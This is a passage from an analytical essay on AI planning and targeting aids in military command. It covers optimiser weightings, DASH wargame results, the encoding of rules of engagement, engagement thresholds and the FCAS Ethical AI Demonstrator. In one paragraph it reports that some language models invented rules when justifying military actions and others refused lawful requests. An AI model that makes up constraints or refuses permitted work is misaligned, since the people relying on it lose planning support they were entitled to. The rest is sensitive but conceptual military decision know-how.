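Suppose one plan destroys every target but loses one of four crewed aircraft, while another destroys three quarters of the target value and loses none. On the two main terms, the first plan scores 0.66 and the second 0.65, so the software ranks the first plan higher. The weights on these terms differ by 0.05, and swapping them reverses the order. Bagci and colleagues describe the weights as a modelling choice. In this example, that choice determines whether the software recommends a plan that loses an aircraft and possibly its crew.

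A limit works differently, because no score can compensate for breaking it. CONCORD records a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving crewed aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if any crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. The plan with heavier losses would break the first limit. A version trained on the score alone earned the highest score of all the versions but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. The score did not include closed airspace or the fuel reserve, so this version had almost no way to learn about them. A system can likewise violate any requirement that a commander takes for granted and nobody enters.

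Even a stated limit can be ambiguous. Combat is uncertain, so a limit usually becomes a tolerated rate of violations, such as 5%, and someone must specify what the 5% applies to. Bagci and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely situations, one easier than the other. A risky plan is worth 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time in both. A cautious plan is worth 0.8 and never breaks a limit in the easier situation, but breaks one 10% of the time in the harder situation. Standing down is worth 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

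| How the 5% limit applies | Easier situation | Harder situation | Average value | Violations in the harder situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Risky plan | Risky plan | 1.00 | 60% |
| To the average of both situations | Cautious plan | Cautious plan | 0.80 | 10% |
| To each situation separately | Cautious plan | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |

In the simulator, a planner can likewise keep its average violation rate within the 5% limit while its rate in one of the five scenarios is almost four times that limit. The researchers' own method accepts only plans that pass a learned risk check, and its estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario. A good average does not protect a crew assigned to the hardest mission, so the limit should apply to each type of mission.

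### Optimisers and language models

CONCORD is an optimiser, a program that looks for the plan with the highest score. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes another, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency for a ground battalion. Sixteen platoons and 14 possible positions allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, far too many to test. The program first simulates 256 varied arrangements, then alters and recombines the better ones. For ten platoons, it needs only about 4,500 simulations.

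Optimisers typically err by solving the wrong problem well. The Swedish simulation ignores terrain and weather, and its enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the battle develops. The top-ranked arrangement is therefore the best one found against an enemy that never adapts. The scores don't show this limitation, because the same simplified model produced them all.

Language models can take intent stated in ordinary words and read the orders and reports that an optimiser cannot use directly. They typically err by leaving something out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. A grading model compared the briefs with 1,257 requirements that planning experts wrote for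 ten such crises.

The best model got 62% of the items right. Across all the models, they supplied 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31%) and also did poorly at foreseeing when the operation would require a decision (38%). Six in ten failures were omissions. The models also made errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so the scores don't show whether a staff would do better, and the models lost some points because of a 3,000-word limit. The pattern still matters for command because omissions are harder for a reader to spot than errors.

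*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that some language models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify military actions, while others refused lawful requests. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine of one model's briefs mid-sentence. A headquarters that relied on such a model could lose its planning tool during a crisis.

Engineers increasingly combine the two kinds of software. In *ARIES-Mission2* (2026), a model that reads images and text identifies the places a drone should visit, but suggests an order that makes the drone double back. A route optimiser corrects the order in 0.16 seconds, while the model's part of the work takes 19 seconds. Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning*, added a memory and a "coach" agent to a language model that plans civilian flights, and up to 93.8% of the plans were valid. *IFPV* (2026) tests plans against a simulated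 opponent and reports 19.4% more mission success than a language model planning in a single step. These checks catch routes that an aircraft cannot fly and attacks that fail in simulation, but they are less likely to catch a consideration missing from both the plan and the simulation.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series uses a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In each of the first three rounds, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for one of these decisions. The Air Force wants software that drafts plans as a staff officer would and leaves people to give the orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making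 ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested tools for identifying which actions towards a given object are possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to resupplying it. Four companies and a military software team built the tools. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated battle without them, then through a similar one with them. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell "seven-fold". The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar rate of error.

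DASH 2 followed in July, with six companies and a military team. Their tools had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. The software was again about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

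Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three, but that not all of the software's plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He said that two weeks had left no time to build in all the checks. A participating battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools also gave inaccurate results and sometimes failed to recognise a message.

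In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes, fuel and timing. Seven teams took part again, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically needed 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

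The Air Force then linked the three functions in a May 2026 trial called MASH. One tool recommended actions, a second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and a third added the support each plan needed. Airmen and Space Force members operated the tools and judged their logic. One battle manager reported that the team now had time for five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The full data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

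In another DASH in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A member of the Space Force led the crew. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle and problems with no perfect answer, which makes this round closer to real command than the earlier ones. Henley's longer official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or validity.

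### What the results support

The gain in speed is credible because it was large and recurred with different tasks, tools and crews. Practice may explain some of it, since the DASH 1 crews always worked without the tools first, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 19 minutes to one.

The comparison of quality in DASH 3 is much weaker. It compares the best of seven teams' tools with the people as a group, which favours the software even if all the tools are equally good. If each tool had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93% through luck alone. The official account omits the other tools' scores and the number of plans behind the percentages.

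Colonel Ohlund, whose team runs the series, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the people also worked at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and the operators forgot much of it under pressure. The company with the 97% score had cleaned all the data and rewritten the narrative guidance so that its software could process them. A real headquarters may have no time for that preparation when new orders arrive. But people in a real war would also face stress and unfamiliar problems, so the 48% score is also a reason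 for concern about unaided planning.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, and did not explain in its summaries what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Viability is also a low standard, since a viable plan can still be worse than another. Weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2, was not fully simulated in DASH 3, and organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore little evidence that developers had solved the problem with infrared weapons and cloud. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

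### Three hundred plans for one problem

More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for the hour's output. If 70% of the plans were valid, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be unusable, though the 70% figure is for one company, which may not have been one of the two with 6,000 solutions. An error rate "on par" with people's is less reassuring at this volume, because 30 times as many plans would contain 30 times as many faulty ones.

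Ohlund defends generating many plans because machines can explore many routes, supporting forces and timings, and people can keep several options open as a battle develops. This is a good reason to have the software search widely, but no one has to read everything it produces. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their results, and battle managers chose from the list.

A short list can still contain errors. If the software shows three plans, each with a 70% chance of being valid, and the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one plan is valid but only a 34% chance that all three are. A good ranking should help by moving faulty plans down the list. But the errors in DASH 2 were probably not independent. If one change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, at least two thirds of that company's invalid recommendations had a common cause. A battle manager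 might therefore see three plans that all depend on infrared weapons on a cloudy day, and comparing them would not expose the fault.

### Control through the ranking and the menu

Shortening the list also gives part of the decision to whoever designed the ranking. Ohlund said the software in DASH 2 ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The public accounts do not explain how the developers turned intent into a ranking. If a company's engineers set the weights, they have made a judgement about acceptable losses that the commander should make.

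*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model to assign interceptors to targets without predefined weights. The tool is more flexible because nobody has to anticipate every trade-off, but a commander who disagrees with the result has no weights to correct and can only reword the request.

The range of actions on offer matters as much as their order. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) gave language models a list of 30 military actions, 15 of which involved physical force, and warns that this mix may have made the models more aggressive. The experiment did not isolate that effect, so it remains a plausible concern. The influence of the list is more certain when people choose from one a machine has written, because they are unlikely to choose an action that isn't on it.

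In a chain like MASH, the first tool limits the options that the later tools consider. If it lists only ways to attack the unknown aircraft, the second tool will find the best weapon and the third the best route and support, but the option to escort the aircraft and keep watching will never appear on the screen. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If three linked tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result will be fully correct only about 73% of the time. People need to be able to see and change the output after each step, especially the first.

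Ohlund wants software to help staff present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". Koch demands that people keep full superiority over which actions remain open to them. That demand is harder to meet because the commander must also be able to change the menu.

### Designing the commander's choice

The software should search thousands of plans and show a few that differ in substance. Many plans can amount to the same choice. Of CONCORD's 8,640 combinations, 2,304 amount to the same decision to stand down. Schubert and colleagues group arrangements with similar structures and outcomes so that a commander can compare the groups. For the unknown aircraft, a useful list might include intercepting it with fighters, preparing a missile battery, and continuing to observe it with another sensor. Because options can fail for the same reason, at least one should not rely on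 the main assumption behind the others, such as clear weather or a working data link. The DASH accounts contain no measurement of how many options a battle manager can compare under pressure, so designers have to find this number in trials.

Each option should have its main assumptions listed beside it. A note that read "requires clear sky; cloud forecast from 14:00" would have made the problem in Claude's example obvious. The ranking also needs an explanation. Scores of 0.66 and 0.65 imply more precision than the model has and don't explain the order. A statement such as "the first plan destroys more and probably loses one aircraft; the order reverses if survival matters more than destruction" lets a commander decide which matters more. DASH 2 tools often displayed reasons for their rankings, which operators said gave them confidence. Written reasons are most useful when the officer can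 compare them with the actual weights and limits.

Commanders should be able to edit the intent itself and see the list change. A language model could help by translating "keep the tankers out of missile range" into a minimum distance. An officer would confirm that distance before the optimiser starts, because any misreading affects every plan that follows. When the commander changes a limit during the battle, as in the July 2026 scenarios, the software also has to retest plans that people have already approved. A battle manager should be free to tighten a limit but should need the commander's consent to relax one.

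The list must also include the option to reject every plan. CONCORD treats standing down as a plan, and Bagci and colleagues argue that a tool should recommend it only when no acceptable plan exists, which is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time, testers need 59 trials without a violation, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A program that learns to avoid anything risky may never collect those trials, and it will then stand down every time and have a perfect safety record. The display should therefore distinguish between "every plan tested exceeds the limit" and "too few tests to approve any plan".

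Standing down is also less safe in air defence than in a planned strike. A strike can often wait a day, but the unknown aircraft keeps flying towards allied territory while the battle manager looks for a better option. If rejecting the list means 19 minutes of manual planning, people will tend to accept the top entry whatever its quality. They need a quick alternative, such as a standing plan from headquarters or a new search with different limits.

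In some cases people should plan before they see the machine's draft. The strongest reason is the pattern of omissions in MA-Bench, because staff who start from a fluent machine draft may never notice what it leaves out. They could first write down the main decisions, risks and gaps in their knowledge, then compare these with the machine's version. Forming their own view first would also limit automation bias. This approach suits the choice of objectives, which shapes everything later, and the preparation of the next day's tasking order, for which a headquarters has hours, but it does not suit a battle manager who has one minute.

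Commanders who plan first should still consider the machine's options afterwards. One battle manager in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that their first idea for investigating a target was always to send a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The software listed weapons and sensors from other services that the battle manager had never learned to use.

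## Turning rules of engagement into software

A short list of good plans for the unknown aircraft can still include one that the battle manager is not allowed to carry out. The missile's path might cross an airliner corridor, or a national restriction might bar the assigned crew. A legal adviser in the headquarters looks for such problems, but a battle manager with one minute to decide has no time to ask. The normative assistance that Koch wants would make this check in software. He argues that the rules for a mission can be so complex that commanders will need "synthetic legal advisors" to find permitted options in fast operations. According to FCAS Forum's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, the expert panel on FCAS also wants to link ethical requirements with the rules of engagement as a foundation for the system's design.

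### From a proposed action to a finding

A check starts with an exact description of the action: who would use which weapon against which track, where, when and on whose authority. The software adds facts from the situation picture, applies each rule, and returns a finding with its grounds, meaning the rule and the facts behind the result. Suppose the battle manager proposes to fire a surface-to-air missile at the unknown aircraft. With invented rules, the result might look like this:

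| Rule | Fact used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No engagement within 20 km of the airliner corridor | Track is 35 km away, give or take 2 km | Met |
| The battery may fire only between 04:00 and 08:00 | The time is 05:40 | Met |
| Fire only at aircraft that are at least 98% likely to be hostile | 39%, from one classifier | Not met |
| Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive | Debris could fall on a town | Commander must judge |

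One unmet rule bars the shot. The battle manager can also see from the grounds that the next step is to get better evidence of the aircraft's identity. In the last row, the software returns a question because it has no sound way to compute the answer.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a legal control system for AI agents that similarly allows an act, denies it, or refers it to a named commander. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs paragraphs of it with fixed rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer can then compare each rule with the paragraph it is supposed to express. Blycha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

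Koch would start more modestly. His Ethical AI Demonstrator lets the user check a suspected target against the rules of engagement, to the extent that "deterministic algorithms" can help. The first assistants would handle only the simple rules, leave the complex ones to people, and let users query the information behind each finding.

### Which rules translate

In his contribution to *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen?* (Färber, Singer and colleagues, 2022), the German lawyer Tassilo Singer, whose comments inspired Koch's account, sorts the rules by the abilities they demand. Some need only abilities that a machine can have under defined technical conditions. Others require an ethical, moral or legal weighing that depends on the situation, and Singer thinks programmers can hardly reduce these rules to a procedure.

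No-fly zones, time windows and lists of protected sites translate well into software because people have already made the judgement and written it down as coordinates, times and names. The software only has to compare these with the facts, which may be uncertain. If a track's estimated position is 2 km outside a zone and the error has a standard deviation of 2 km, there is about a 16% chance that the aircraft is inside. The rule therefore needs a safety margin or a required level of certainty.

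The principle of distinction, which permits attacks only on military objectives, can be partly turned into software. Singer breaks it into steps: someone sets a criterion, a person or machine detects the objects that meet it and sorts them into classes, and the force then treats the classes differently. The law requires the parties to a conflict to ensure the distinction is made, but does not require a human to make it. A trained model can tell a tank from a car, so software can do the detecting and sorting.

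Software is much less reliable with objects that become military through their use or purpose, which also count as military objectives under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that protects victims of armed conflict. A sensor may recognise a civilian type of transport aircraft without revealing whether it carries tourists or troops. Singer writes that current models lack the understanding of context needed for such cases and that suitable training data do not exist. A headquarters could therefore encode the rule for enemy fighters but still need a person to judge chartered transports.

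### Proportionality as a fraction

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Koch gives it as his example of a rule that is hard to translate into software. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise expects that weighing a threat against the risks of a response will usually involve human control.

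Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, attempt the translation anyway. Their rule for a legal attack is:

incidental harm / military advantage ≤ highest acceptable ratio

The three numbers are hard to find. Kwik and colleagues suggest that people score the possible results of attacks for harm and advantage, and that a program learns from these scores to rate new cases. Suppose enemy commanders are meeting in a hotel. One group scores the advantage of killing them at 20, another at 10, and both score the civilian harm at 15. If the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage is 1, software trained on the first group's scores computes 0.75 and classifies the attack as legal, while software trained on the second group's scores computes 1.5 and classifies it as illegal.

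Such disagreement is normal. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) use a similar case in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* and accept that equally reasonable commanders might decide it differently. The law allows for this because its standard is what a reasonable attacker would conclude in the same circumstances. Using a fixed ratio means accepting one reasonable answer and treating the others as illegal.

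Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be transparent but accept less transparency in the estimates of harm and advantage, because lawyers often describe those estimates as qualitative and subjective. But for proportionality, transparency matters more in the estimates. The test is a division that anyone can check, whereas an inquiry into the attack on the hotel would argue about whether the advantage was 20 or 10.

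A score can also include legally irrelevant factors. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI system jointly assessing proportionality. The model makes military advantage depend partly on authority, and in one result the advantage falls below zero while collateral damage stays high. Under the law, military advantage depends on what the attack would achieve, however a headquarters divides authority between people and software.

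Comparisons are easier to encode. As Zurek and colleagues point out, all commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires such a comparison. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software could warn that a proposed plan is worse than another on the list without being given an acceptable ratio.

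Even this rule is easy to mistranslate. Kwik and colleagues' formula selects the first of two targets if the advantages are similar and the first involves less harm, and otherwise selects the second. A programmer who copied it literally would make the software select the second target whenever the advantages are not similar, a case the article does not cover. Somebody must also decide how close two advantages have to be to count as similar.

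### What a 98% threshold means

Rules that depend on identification need a threshold. In Koch's example, the system may classify a target as a combatant only above a certain probability, and below it cannot attack automatically. Decision theory shows what value judgement such a number contains. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is a real threat, Cw the cost of a wrong engagement, and Cm the cost of missing a real threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice once p exceeds:

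p* = Cw / (Cw + Cm)

A threshold of 98% is correct only if Cw, the harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft, is 49 times Cm, the harm of letting an attacker through, because 49 / (49 + 1) = 0.98. A commander who sets this threshold has made that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong engagement relative to a missed threat | Wrong engagements per 100 at the threshold |
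|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 98% | 49 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that the system is calibrated. If its 98% ratings are right only 90% of the time, ten engagements in 100 are wrong instead of two, as if the commander had chosen a weight of 9 instead of 49. Double counting would do far more damage. The display rated every double-counted track in the earlier example at 95%, so a 90% threshold would let them all through, and 61 of every 100 engagements would hit a harmless aircraft.

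Koch himself objects to such parameters, calling their use limited because a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. Officers who rely on judgement also make mistakes at some rate, and a written number at least lets others challenge it. But a headquarters that approves a 98% threshold has come close to accepting a quota of mistakes in advance, which an officer who makes a mistake while trying to avoid them all has not done.

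A further problem is that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A track at 98.5% passes the threshold, but firing at once would breach that duty if the patrolling fighters could inspect the aircraft within a minute and there is time to wait. The formula omits this option because it compares only firing with holding fire. A threshold can therefore justify banning automated fire below it, but passing it is not enough to justify an attack.

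One threshold also cannot suit every target, because the harm from a mistake varies. The software might mistake an airliner with 200 passengers for a bomber, or a weather balloon for a reconnaissance drone. If shooting down the balloon and missing the drone are about equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 50%. For the airliner, even 98% may be far too low. Separate thresholds would fit better, but someone would have to compare more kinds of loss in advance, including loss of life.

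Koch notes that military documents already attach numbers to words. In the procedures he cites, "possibly" means below 30%, "likely" means 30% to 90%, and "probable" means above 90%. These bands are too wide for decisions about force. The aircraft at 39% would be "likely" hostile, and so would an object at 84%, the figure in Singer's example of software that recognises a type of warship. "Probable" covers both 91% and 99.9%, which imply weights of about 10 and 999 when used as thresholds. A rule that allowed fire at "probable" targets would therefore let whoever programmed it choose between levels of caution that differ a hundredfold.

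### Limits, locks and keys

No single parameter is reliable enough, so Koch wants to combine several rules and thresholds into a "box" around automated engagement. People set its hard outer limits before the mission, such as the area, the time period and the permitted types of target. Limits on area and time are especially valuable because they hold even when the classifier is wrong. For example, a battery that can fire automatically only over a closed stretch of sea, for one hour, will not hit an airliner on its normal route.

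In Blycha and colleagues' design, a chip in the aircraft stores these limits before launch and applies them without a radio link. If the aircraft is out of contact when it reaches a limit, its authority lapses. An order to stop takes effect only once it reaches the aircraft, so while the link is down, the commander controls the aircraft only through the stored limits. Those limits should therefore be tighter for missions on which planners expect to lose contact.

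Koch also wants a tamper lock that blocks all automated engagement if anyone interferes with the system's control, until an authorised person unlocks it with special keys. The lock should protect the rules and parameters as well as the program, since changing a parameter from 98 to 89 could do as much harm as rewriting the code. Blycha and colleagues extend the idea to software that continues to learn. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for withdrawing the system's authority, because the software would no longer be the version that passed its legal review.

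An attacker who cannot take over a missile battery may instead trigger its lock just before a raid. Koch's version limits the damage by blocking only automated engagement, so the crew can still fire manually. If one officer holds the keys to the lock, an enemy or a careless insider needs to mislead only that person, but if the holders are hard to reach, the battery may stay locked through the attack. Blycha and colleagues require several designated officers, each with a separately administered system, to approve certain classes of engagement, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force. The same arrangement could govern unlocking if enough key holders are on duty.

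Authorised people also need to be able to change parameters. Koch favours adjustable ones because they let a force adapt the system to a mission and enter special reservations. The air commander should control the identification threshold, because it is a choice between two kinds of loss. A national restriction should be controlled by the nation that imposed it, whose red card holder can already veto tasks. The manufacturer should control neither. A log should record the old value, who changed it, when and why. Otherwise, an inquiry could not establish which rules applied at the time of firing.

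Letting a battle manager tighten limits freely works less well for thresholds than for plans. Raising the threshold from 98% to 99.9% during a missile attack lets more missiles through, even though the change looks cautious. The commander should at least receive immediate notice of such a change.

### Conflicting rules and outdated lists

Rules that are clear on their own can conflict. Suppose the commander has declared "weapons free" in a zone, and the unknown aircraft enters an airliner corridor that crosses it. One rule permits fire and another forbids it. Programmers can settle this case in advance by giving prohibitions priority over permissions.

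Conflicting duties are harder to turn into software. A crew might be ordered to protect a hospital from missiles but forbidden to fire over it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs such cases from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which every available choice harms someone. The cases range from openly contradictory goals to less obvious conflicts, and the paper argues that in each one a device provably cannot meet the standards set for it. A human crew could not satisfy contradictory rules either, but it can decide to break one and explain why. For Koch, responsibility includes this willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other.

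Staff can find many conflicts between rules before a mission by simulating thousands of situations and looking for those in which every action breaks a rule. Coalitions need this most, because each nation brings its own restrictions. Blycha and colleagues propose that allied systems apply the same version of the agreed restrictions. But if the rules change during the battle, as they did in the DASH round of July 2026, an aircraft that is out of contact continues under the old ones. When a conflict arises that nobody foresaw, the software should show both rules to the officer with authority to choose between them.

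Outdated lists cause failures that are harder to notice. A list of protected sites may be correct in the morning and wrong by evening because a field hospital has moved or families have taken shelter in an empty factory. Blycha and colleagues' design rejects data that fail a check of origin or integrity, which protects against forgery but would not stop a genuine list from last month.

If a site is not on the protected list, the software should report "not on the list of 3 May" instead of "no protected site". Each entry needs a date by which someone must recheck it, and an overdue site should stay protected until then. Keeping the list current requires information from outside the air force. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) recommends investment in digital systems that track the civilian environment, and improved secure communication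 among civilians, aid organisations, governments and militaries.

### Better compliance or a false sense of it

The strongest practical argument for encoding rules is consistency. Software applies the same check to the first engagement of a shift and the fiftieth, when the crew is tired. Writing the rules as code also makes staff settle ambiguities, such as what "similar advantage" means, before the mission. Singer argues that if AI demonstrably identified targets better or spared protected people more effectively, the legal duty to take precautions could require forces to use it where reasonable.

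However, Singer rules out numerical valuations of human life in a footnote, citing a 2006 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The ruling concerned peacetime, so it does not forbid the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage that the law of armed conflict requires of commanders in war. But it makes a fixed exchange rate between lives hard to defend in a German system, and the threshold formula contains such a rate whenever Cw stands for passengers and Cm for people on the ground.

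A second objection is that the finding could draw attention to the rules software checks best and away from the one that most needs thought. If better evidence raised the unknown aircraft's probability to 99%, three of the four rows in the first table would read "met", and a hurried officer might treat the fourth, the question of civilian harm, as a formality. To reduce this risk, the display could put the open question first, ask the officer for a reason in words, and never show an overall verdict of "lawful".

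Whether encoding helps therefore depends largely on how people use the findings, which experiments can measure. Singer proposes that future law require an "equivalence test", in which lawyers would compare decisions made with AI against decisions made by people alone in simulated cases, including borderline situations and clear violations. The clear violations would be more informative, because reasonable commanders disagree on borderline cases and there is no single correct answer to match.

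Until such results exist, the safest use of encoded rules is to block prohibited actions and point out less harmful alternatives. In air defence, a mistaken block can also lead to deaths, so the commander who set a limit must be able to lift it quickly. Decisions about whether an attack is proportionate should stay with people, who remain legally responsible for them regardless. Koch expects software to take over more of the rules as operators' trust in it grows. Trust is a poor guide for that step, because operators can come to rely on a system only because they have not yet seen it fail. Software should take over each further rule only after that rule passes the equivalence test.

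## Checking a recommendation before approving it

A rules check depends on the label it starts from. If software has mistaken a truck for a missile launcher, every rule about hostile targets will return the wrong finding, so a person is supposed to check the label before approving anything. Koch's reflective assistance is meant to support that person. Koch and Grohs (2023), in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, summarize its purpose as the question of whether the situation picture is reliable, plausible and intact. The person can err by approving a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one, and a display that reduces one error may increase the other.

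### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

Koch's group built the Ethical AI Demonstrator to let users try this check. Airbus commissioned it in 2021 from Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich firm DMI Solutions. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* says the partners planned to involve former fighter pilots and hoped to lay foundations for the later certification and "ethical approval" of FCAS.

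In the scenario in FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), an air force wants to destroy a power relay station near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. The enemy protects it with the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system that carries missiles and cannon on a truck. An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force to find the launchers. Two batteries already guard the station and two more move in during the scenario, while military convoys cross the area and distract the observer. Crews can hide the weapons under tarpaulins, and many civilian and friendly military trucks look like the SA-22.

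The user plays the payload operator, who controls the aircraft's sensors. Recognition software highlights suspected launchers in the video and gives each a type and a confidence figure. The user confirms each detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. The 2021 slides show four highlighted objects with confidence figures of 62%, 65%, 70% and 83%. If those figures are calibrated and the errors independent, a user who confirmed all four as SA-22s would have a 77% chance of approving at least one wrong target.

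Koch wants an optional dialogue to give the operator more detail about each object:

| Part of the dialogue | What the operator sees | Example of an error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Magnified image | An enlarged view of the object | A crane where the cannon should be |
| Features used | Highlighting on the parts that led to the classification | Software that reacted to a shadow |
| Deciding sensor | The sensor that "tipped the scales", with a confidence level for each type | A label that rests on the camera alone |
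| Rules check | Findings on the rules that software can test | A target inside a protected area |

The magnified image is evidence about the object, while the highlighting and the deciding sensor are evidence about how the software reached its answer. This second kind of evidence helps only if the operator can judge whether the way it reached the answer was sound.

Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, describe the version that the partners built. It plays a synthetic video from Airbus's pilot-training simulator. The recognition software is a real Airbus product, which the team received as a black box, so they explained its output with LIME, a method that needs no access to a model's inner workings. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, for example with different patches covered, and records how the model's confidence changes. It then fits a simple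 approximation:

confidence ≈ starting value + sum of the weights of all visible patches

Patches with large weights light up on a heatmap. Suppose covering the cannon lowers the confidence from 83% to 40%, while covering the wheels lowers it only to 81%. The cannon will then be the brightest area. A wooden dummy cannon could light up in the same way, because the heatmap shows which part of the picture affected the software's result, not whether the software identified that part correctly. At a meeting in Berlin, the developers explained that camouflage can deceive the recogniser, according to FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022).

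Osswald and colleagues describe the video, the three buttons and the heatmap, but they don't describe a comparison of sensors or a rules check. The 2021 slides have fields for rules of engagement and signals intelligence, but both are empty. The finished software collects users' reactions, but neither Osswald and colleagues nor the forum's minutes report results from user trials. In March 2023, Koch and Grohs presented a proposed extension, to be part of an FCAS prototyping laboratory where the German air force could give feedback. Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS* describes the institute's later study of an interface for operating several unmanned systems at once. The demonstrator has given officers, engineers and politicians something concrete to discuss, but it has produced no public evidence that its display helps anyone catch a mistake.

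Koch's original plan could produce such evidence, because users were to search for vehicles both with and without AI support, but two features of the task would need to change first. In the slides, the operator's task is to assess as many tracks as possible before the enemy shoots the aircraft down, which rewards speed regardless of accuracy. The buttons also apply only to objects the software has detected. If the software misses a launcher under a tarpaulin, the operator has nothing to confirm or reject, so a trial should also count the launchers that nobody reported.

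### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

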